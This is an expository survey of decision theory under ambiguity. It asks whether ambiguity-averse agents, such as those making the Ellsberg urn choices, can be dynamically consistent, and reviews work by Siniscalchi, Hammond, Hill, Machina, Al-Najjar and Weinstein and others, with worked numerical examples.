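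An agent may have to adopt implausible beliefs to justify its plan. Lim and Park examine this problem for minimax regret, a criterion for choosing statistical procedures before seeing data. A procedure's regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one, and the criterion picks the procedure with the smallest maximum regret. This procedure is typically the best choice under some *least favourable prior*. An agent that updates that prior by Bayes' rule will then have a belief that justifies following the procedure after seeing the data.

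In an example Lim and Park take from Jörg Stoye, an old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and a new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule selects the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number. That number is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the old treatment, even though its success rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior assigns probability one to the true rates differing by one fixed amount, about 2.3 percentage points here. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. After seeing these results, a researcher could follow the rule only by reasoning from a belief that the data make very hard to defend.

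Lim and Park propose criteria that take the worst case separately after each possible dataset and then average over the datasets. This restores consistency, but the researcher must supply probabilities for the data in advance.

### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi lets the agent's preferences change and assumes the agent foresees the change. This approach, called *consistent planning*, goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s on people whose tastes change over time. The agent works out what it will do at each later point, then chooses the best of the plans it will actually carry out.

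Siniscalchi's example adds a safe option to the urn problem. Before any news, the agent can accept a payoff of 1/2 if the ball is red or blue, or wait and choose a colour after hearing "not green". Green pays 1 either way. With the priors used above, the plans have these initial values:

- Waiting and then betting on blue is worth 2/3.
- Taking the safe option is worth 7/12.
- Waiting and then betting on red is worth 1/2.

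An agent that does not foresee its change of mind waits, intending to bet on blue, and then bets on red. It ends up with the plan it originally ranked last. A consistent planner foresees that it would bet on red, so it takes the safe option. It avoids the worst plan but cannot get the best one unless it can commit to betting on blue.

The agent may also turn down free information. Suppose it has the ticket and can bet either now or after hearing whether the ball is green. If it bets now, it chooses blue, which is worth 2/3, but if it waits, it will choose red, which is worth 1/2. It would therefore give up as much as 1/6 to bet without hearing the news. Siniscalchi explains that the agent is avoiding the chance to choose again, rather than the information itself. It would lose nothing by hearing the news if it were bound to its bet on blue.

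Siniscalchi derives consistent planning from the agent's initial ranking of whole decision problems, whereas earlier economists often described it as a game between a person's present and future selves. In the urn, a consistent planner is indifferent between having to bet on red later and having a later choice of red or blue, but it would prefer having to bet on blue. This ranking reveals that it expects to choose red and wishes it would not. The method works for any updating rule. It also does not require P2, so it covers agents that make Allais's choices.

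### Leaving some acts unranked

An agent with Bewley's incomplete preferences can keep many priors and remain dynamically consistent. Such an agent prefers one act to another exactly when it has higher expected utility under every prior. If two acts differ only on an event E, updating a prior on E never changes which act has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore ranks the two acts the same way before and after learning E, or leaves them unranked both times.

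In the urn, some priors make blue more likely than red and others make it less likely, so the agent cannot rank the two bets, with or without the ticket. The agent still cannot rank them after hearing "not green", so it has no preference to reverse. Bewley's model is thus consistent with ambiguity but does not produce the Ellsberg choices.

The agent may still have to bet, so *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* combines Bewley's ranking with a second, complete ranking for unavoidable choices. After the agent learns E, the complete ranking must respect every comparison on which all the priors agreed. It must also favour a sure outcome over an act unless the act was at least as good under every prior. With some basic conditions, these requirements imply that the agent updates prior by prior and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility. If it chooses in the same way before the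 news, it plans to bet on blue and then bets on red, as before. It could avoid this by sticking to its plan whenever its priors disagree, but then its choice would once again depend on the plan as well as the news.

### Planning for what the agent expects to learn

Hill argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency uses the wrong contingencies, because people plan for what they expect to learn, which may differ from the events in a theorist's decision tree.

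His example is an investor considering a start-up that is testing its only drug. She has solid evidence that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but does not know how the remaining probability divides between good and bad. Regular, good and bad performance correspond to red, blue and green in the urn, and her preferences between investments follow the Ellsberg pattern. The standard argument assumes that she expects to hear either "bad" or "not bad", but she might also think that the company could announce nothing. In that case, if she is choosing between a bet that pays on regular or bad performance and one that pays on good or bad performance, she could prefer the first after "not bad" and the second after no announcement.

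Hill's condition applies when the investor would find one act at least as good as another in every contingency she envisages. She must then also find it at least as good now, and strictly better if it would be strictly better in any of those contingencies. Here her preference between the acts differs across contingencies, so the condition allows her to prefer either one now. In Hill's numerical version, she gives "no announcement" a probability of 2/3 and makes both Ellsberg choices without violating the condition. However, the numbers fit her evidence imperfectly, because her initial priors for regular performance range from 5/18 to 17/36, while her evidence put the chance at 1/3.

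The argument is persuasive when people are unsure what they will learn. It is weaker for the urn, because an experimenter can simply tell the subject that she will learn whether the ball is green. Hill proves that an agent who expects to learn this and satisfies his condition must have a rectangular set of priors, which rules out the Ellsberg choices. He concludes that a consistent agent who makes those choices must be expecting something else. But if the subject believes the experimenter and still makes the Ellsberg choices, she violates Hill's condition too. So when the agent knows the tree, Hill's proposal rules out the Ellsberg choices, just as Epstein and Schneider's does.

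Hill also denies that ambiguity-averse agents must avoid free information. He argues that agreeing to receive information can change an agent's beliefs before the information arrives, because it changes what the agent expects to believe later. For an agent that satisfies his condition, he proves that information has non-negative value for every set of options if and only if the agent's set of priors after accepting the offer is contained in its set after declining. Hill explains a refusal by saying that the agent would lose other information it had expected to receive if it accepted.

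Suppose the agent in the urn example keeps its original set of priors if it declines to hear whether the ball is green. If it agrees to hear, its new set must be rectangular. For the new set to lie inside the original one, each of its priors must also give red a probability of exactly 1/3. A set can meet both requirements only if it contains a single prior. Agreeing to listen would therefore have to remove all the agent's ambiguity about the blue and green balls before it heard anything about them.

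## Does rationality require dynamic consistency?

The urn agent can make both Ellsberg choices if it abandons plans, takes account of forgone payoffs or sometimes turns down information. Epstein and Le Breton's theorem doesn't show that any of this is irrational, because it assumes dynamic consistency without justifying it. The justification has to come from a *coherence argument*, which is an argument that an agent's beliefs or preferences must have a certain structure because violating some consistency condition would harm the agent. Two well-known coherence arguments, one about decision trees and one about bets, are older than the theorem.

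### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, refines an argument that he first published in 1988. It concerns decision trees in which the agent makes choices, chance devices with known probabilities produce results, and the agent learns about the state of the world. The 1988 version rests mainly on three premises:

- The consequences the agent ends up with depend only on which consequences the tree makes available. The shape of the tree is irrelevant.
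- What the agent does at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead.
- Both premises hold for every finite tree.

Hammond calls the first premise consequentialism and the second consistency, which is nearly the reverse of how the literature on ambiguity uses the terms. His "consequentialism" requires the agent to choose after the news as it would have chosen in advance, and his "consistency" requires it to ignore forgone outcomes.

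The independence axiom follows. Suppose the agent prefers lottery λ to lottery μ. In one tree, a chance device lets it choose between them with probability α and otherwise gives it a third lottery, ν. If it reaches the choice, it takes λ, because only the part of the tree ahead matters. Now suppose it must decide before the chance device operates. The same consequences are available, so it must again choose the option containing λ. Mixing both lotteries with ν therefore does not change their ranking. In the urn, the news "not green" corresponds to the chance device and the payoff on green corresponds to ν, so the agent must bet on the same colour with and without the ticket.

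Hammond's premises lead to complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. If preferences are also continuous, the agent maximises expected utility, and under some further conditions it has subjective probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. Like Ghirardato's result, Hammond's excludes the Allais agent and requires the agent to ignore forgone outcomes. Hammond also derives the complete ranking that Epstein and Le Breton assume as P1.

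Hammond's derivation of completeness in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* is weaker than it looks. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on a summary by Grilo (2026), objects that the derivation describes only behaviour. Under Hammond's decision rule, at least one option is always acceptable, and several may be. If two are acceptable, the agent may consider them equally good, or may be unable to compare them and pick one arbitrarily. Both cases count as indifference in the theorem.

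In the 2022 version, the agent must behave in every tree as if it were avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. Hammond illustrates this with an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Regret of this kind comes from a mistake the buyer could have foreseen, not from bad luck.

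It is less clear that the urn agent makes such a mistake. When it hears "not green", it bets on red because it then prefers that bet. The switch goes against its earlier ranking, but carrying out the plan would go against its later one. Hammond can call the switch regrettable only if the two rankings ought to agree, which is the point in dispute. A consistent planner would also deny that the plan to bet on blue was available in the tree, since it knew that it would not carry the plan out.

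Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud reply to Hammond by considering a different kind of news. Their weaker consistency condition still rules out the Ellsberg choices when the agent learns about the ball drawn, but they show that multiple-priors agents can satisfy it when the news only makes the probabilities more precise. Suppose the urn agent learns only whether there are more than 30 blue balls. Each message leaves it with part of its original set of priors. An act's lowest value over the whole set is the smaller of its lowest values over the two parts, so an act that is at least as good as another after both messages was at least as good before. For instance, "blue or green" is worth 2/3 after either message, while "red or green" is worth 2/3 if there are at most 30 blue balls and 1/2 if there are more, since there may be as many as 45. The agent never has to reverse its plan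 after this kind of news. News about the ball drawn can make it do so, and Hammond's third premise requires it to handle that news too.

### Betting against a plan to update

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together lose the agent money in every state. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to depart from Bayes' rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

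Suppose an agent gives each colour in the urn probability 1/3. After "not green", Bayes' rule would raise red to 1/2, but this agent plans to raise it only to 2/5. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three tickets at prices it considers fair:

- A ticket that pays 30 if the ball is red, for 10.
- A ticket that pays 15 if the ball is green, for 5.
- A ticket that pays 3 if the ball is not green, for 2.

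The agent has paid 17. If the ball is green, it collects 15. If the ball is not green, it collects 3, and the bookmaker offers 12 for the ticket on red. The agent now considers 12 a fair price, since 2/5 of 30 is 12, so it sells and also ends up with 15. Either way, it loses 2. If it had planned to use Bayes' rule, it would have asked 15 for the ticket on red, and the bookmaker could not have guaranteed a profit.

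The Dutch book argument for updating assumes that the agent has a single price for each ticket, at which it will either buy or sell. In effect, the argument starts with a single probability measure and shows how that measure should change. A multiple-priors agent has no such price. Suppose a ticket pays 30 if the ball is blue. The urn agent would buy it for at most 5, since the lowest probability of blue is 1/6, and would sell it for no less than 15, since the highest is 1/2. It would not trade at prices in between. The argument therefore gives this agent no reason to adopt a single measure, whereas Epstein and Le Breton derive both the measure and the rule for updating it.

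Epstein and Le Breton's proof compares preferences over acts and does not show that anyone loses money. A sure loss can still arise if the agent fails to foresee its change of mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) make this point in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* with an example that carries over to the 90-ball urn. The agent holds the ticket that pays 1 on green. It can commit now to betting on red, or pay 0.01 to choose a colour after hearing whether the ball is green. It values the ticket plus the plan to bet on blue at 2/3, so it pays. If it hears "not green", it then bets on red. In every state, it is 0.01 worse off than if it had committed to red.

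A consistent planner would foresee this and decline to pay the 0.01 fee. An agent that sticks to its plan would pay the fee and make the bet on blue that it paid for. The sure loss is therefore an argument against naive planning, but not against either of these alternatives.

### Do forgone outcomes matter?

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents that stick to their plans. A consequentialist, as he describes it, cuts off the part of the decision tree that can no longer happen and applies its original preferences to what remains. Machina argues that this procedure is wrong for an agent whose preferences never treated the branches separately. The forgone branches mattered when the agent made its plan, and it has borne their risks, which is different from never having faced them.

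His best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another. She refuses, because he has had his chance. A consequentialist mother with the same preferences would toss the coin again, and keep doing so.

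In Hammond's framework, however, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences, so "Benjamin gets nothing after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "Benjamin gets nothing". The mother can then ignore the past and still refuse. This preserves the premise but weakens it, because if every forgone chance can become part of a consequence, the requirement to look only ahead excludes very little.

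Machina's defence works better for the Allais agent, whose probabilities do not depend on what it would have won, than for the urn agent, whose beliefs about the colours do. Siniscalchi (2009) uses Epstein and Le Breton's work to draw this distinction in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. A lost chance might understandably make someone more cautious, but it is much harder to see why a payoff on green should affect their belief about whether a ball that is not green is red or blue.

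### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Siniscalchi was replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose attack on models of ambiguity aversion appeared with several responses in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in 2009. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who calls the Ellsberg choices rational must also accept what the same preferences lead to over time. They also argue, quoting Epstein and Le Breton in support, that the sets of priors in these models are not beliefs in any useful sense, because beliefs should respond only to facts. The agent in these models can keep its plans only if something other than facts influences how it updates.

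Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost case concerns an agent that keeps its plans. Suppose a ball is drawn from the 90-ball urn. Before any news, the agent can pay a cost to raise its payoff on green from 0 to 1. It then hears whether the ball is green and, if not, bets on red or blue. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on red, worth 1/3. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on blue, worth 2/3 minus the cost. So it pays a cost of 0.3 and later bets on blue, but it refuses a cost of 0.4 and later bets on red. After "not green", the only difference between the two situations is the 0.3 already spent in the first, and subtracting the same amount from every payoff never changes a multiple-priors agent's ranking. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say the agent should be embarrassed, since economists teach undergraduates to ignore sunk costs.

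Siniscalchi finds the label misleading. If the cost is zero, an agent on the branch with the payoff on green still bets on blue, and one on the branch without it still bets on red. The cost only determines which branch the agent takes. He nevertheless shares some of the discomfort, and gives an example he finds more troubling. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds at most 30 blue balls. Without the payoff on green, it plans to bet on red, and under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule it keeps every prior. After learning "not green", it thinks the probability of red could be anything from 1/2 to 1. With the payoff on green, betting on blue is among its best plans. If it adopts that plan, the rule discards every prior except the one with exactly 30 blue balls, so after "not green" it is certain that red and blue are equally likely. Ellsberg and most later theorists take ambiguity to depend on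 the agent's information, but here the agent has the same information in both cases and the ambiguity disappears in only one. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of maintaining dynamic consistency.

The charge about information applies to agents that do change their minds, such as the consistent planner that turns down free news about the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this refusal as aversion to information. Siniscalchi attributes it to the value of commitment, and compares the agent to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2. That person need not like risk, because the gamble also has a much higher average payoff.

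He then changes the example so that the information is useful. If the agent decides now, it can bet on "red or green", worth 1/2, or on blue alone, worth 1/6. If it waits, it learns whether the ball is green. It can collect 1 if the ball is green, and choose between red and blue if it is not. An agent that could commit would wait and plan to bet on blue after "not green". This plan pays if the ball is blue or green, so it is worth 2/3, and the information is worth 1/6. An agent that cannot commit knows that it would switch to red after "not green", so waiting is worth only 1/2, the same as deciding now, and the information is worth nothing to it.

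Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They say that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is defending himself against a physical craving, whereas an agent constructed its model of uncertainty and can revise it. In their view, an agent clever enough to foresee its inconsistency should stop being ambiguity averse. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that dislikes the choices its model implies is free to discard the model, and that the preferences worth studying are those that survive such reflection. If an agent would still switch to red after reflecting, he argues, the demand for dynamic consistency is only the theorist's preference. This seems logically right, but it leaves open whether many people would still switch.

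In his reply, Sujoy Mukerji defends the models on two grounds. Thoughtful agents may find it appealing to take ambiguity into account, and even if they don't, the models help economists explain what people do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are suspicious of a purely descriptive defence, because the same models often assume agents who solve complicated saving and investment problems without error. It would be odd to treat the Ellsberg choices as a mistake and everything else the agent does as fully rational.

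Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees, but doubts that the dynamic problems are fatal. One could equally argue in the other direction that if ambiguity aversion is rational, then planning under ambiguity is difficult and economists will have to accept that. Their usual ideas about beliefs and updating cannot settle the question because they come from probability theory.

Nehring himself thinks a rational agent should leave some options unranked, as Bewley's agent does, and choose among them for *robustness*. His example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. A life of faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if a different one does, and −1 if none does. The agent has the same evidence for each god and is unwilling to settle on any probabilities.

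Choosing one of m faiths at random gives an expected value of 20/m − 11 if any god exists. With more than 20 faiths, this is below −10, so a secular life is better whether or not there is a god. Yet no single faith is ruled out, because an agent that gave that faith's god a probability above 5% would choose it. Nehring argues that the agent has no grounds for giving one god that much weight and the others less, and should therefore choose the secular life. The agent's reasonable choices then depend on the other options available, which violates standard rules about consistent choice from different menus. Those rules are distinct from dynamic consistency, but the example weakens the presumption that a rational agent satisfies every consistency condition that looks attractive by itself.

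### What people do

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make the Ellsberg choices because they apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet on blue may know that there are few blue balls, or may have arranged it, so caution makes sense. People carry that caution into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. If this is right, they might also rely on similar habits when they respond to later news.

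Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this part of behaviour with a variant of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, asking subjects to choose both before and after a signal. Most of the ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, as a Bayesian expected-utility agent would. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency. In 2012, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort had also used a dynamic version of the urn and found that subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency. On this evidence, most ambiguity-averse people do not keep to their plans as Machina's agent does.

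It could still be a good model for them to follow. Many people honour sunk costs, yet economists still teach that they shouldn't. Similarly, the Ellsberg choices aren't shown to be rational just because they are common. Hammond quotes a more relevant test proposed by Itzhak Gilboa, under which behaviour is irrational for a person who would want to change it after seeing it analysed. To apply this test, an experimenter would have to show subjects their own reversals and ask which choice they wanted to take back. Some might give up the original plan, some the later switch, and some neither.

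### Consistent and wrong

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Rejoinder* (2009) credits Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. Dynamic consistency doesn't explain these things either, because an agent can stick to all its plans while being badly mistaken about the world.

Suppose an urn holds 45 red and 45 blue balls. An assistant draws one and reports its colour. The agent believes that the reports are right nine times out of ten, but the assistant actually decides what to say by tossing a coin, without looking at the ball. The agent can buy a ticket for 0.8 that pays 1 if the report is correct. It plans to buy the ticket whichever colour it hears, and it does, expecting to gain 0.1 each time. The ticket wins only half the time, so the agent loses 0.3 on average. Yet its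 plans never change, and it updates by Bayes' rule. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from it, because any ticket might win.

This can happen to any expected-utility agent. Let p be its prior over the states and let q_m be its belief after message m. Suppose that whenever it would find one act at least as good as another after every message, it already finds it at least as good today. Its prior must then be a weighted average of its later beliefs, with some weights λ_m that add up to 1. For every state s to which the prior gives a positive probability, define

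ℓ(m | s) = λ_m × q_m(s) / p(s).

In each such state, these numbers add up to 1 across the messages, so they describe a possible way for the messages to arise. Applying Bayes' rule to p and ℓ gives the beliefs q_m. A theorist can therefore always describe the agent as a Bayesian who thinks that messages arise according to ℓ, but ℓ need not match how they really arise. For the agent with the assistant, the formula gives (1/2 × 0.9) / (1/2) = 0.9 as the probability of hearing "red" when the ball is red, while the true probability is 1/2. More evidence need not correct this error, because if the agent is certain that the assistant is right nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule will preserve that certainty however many of the agent's tickets lose.
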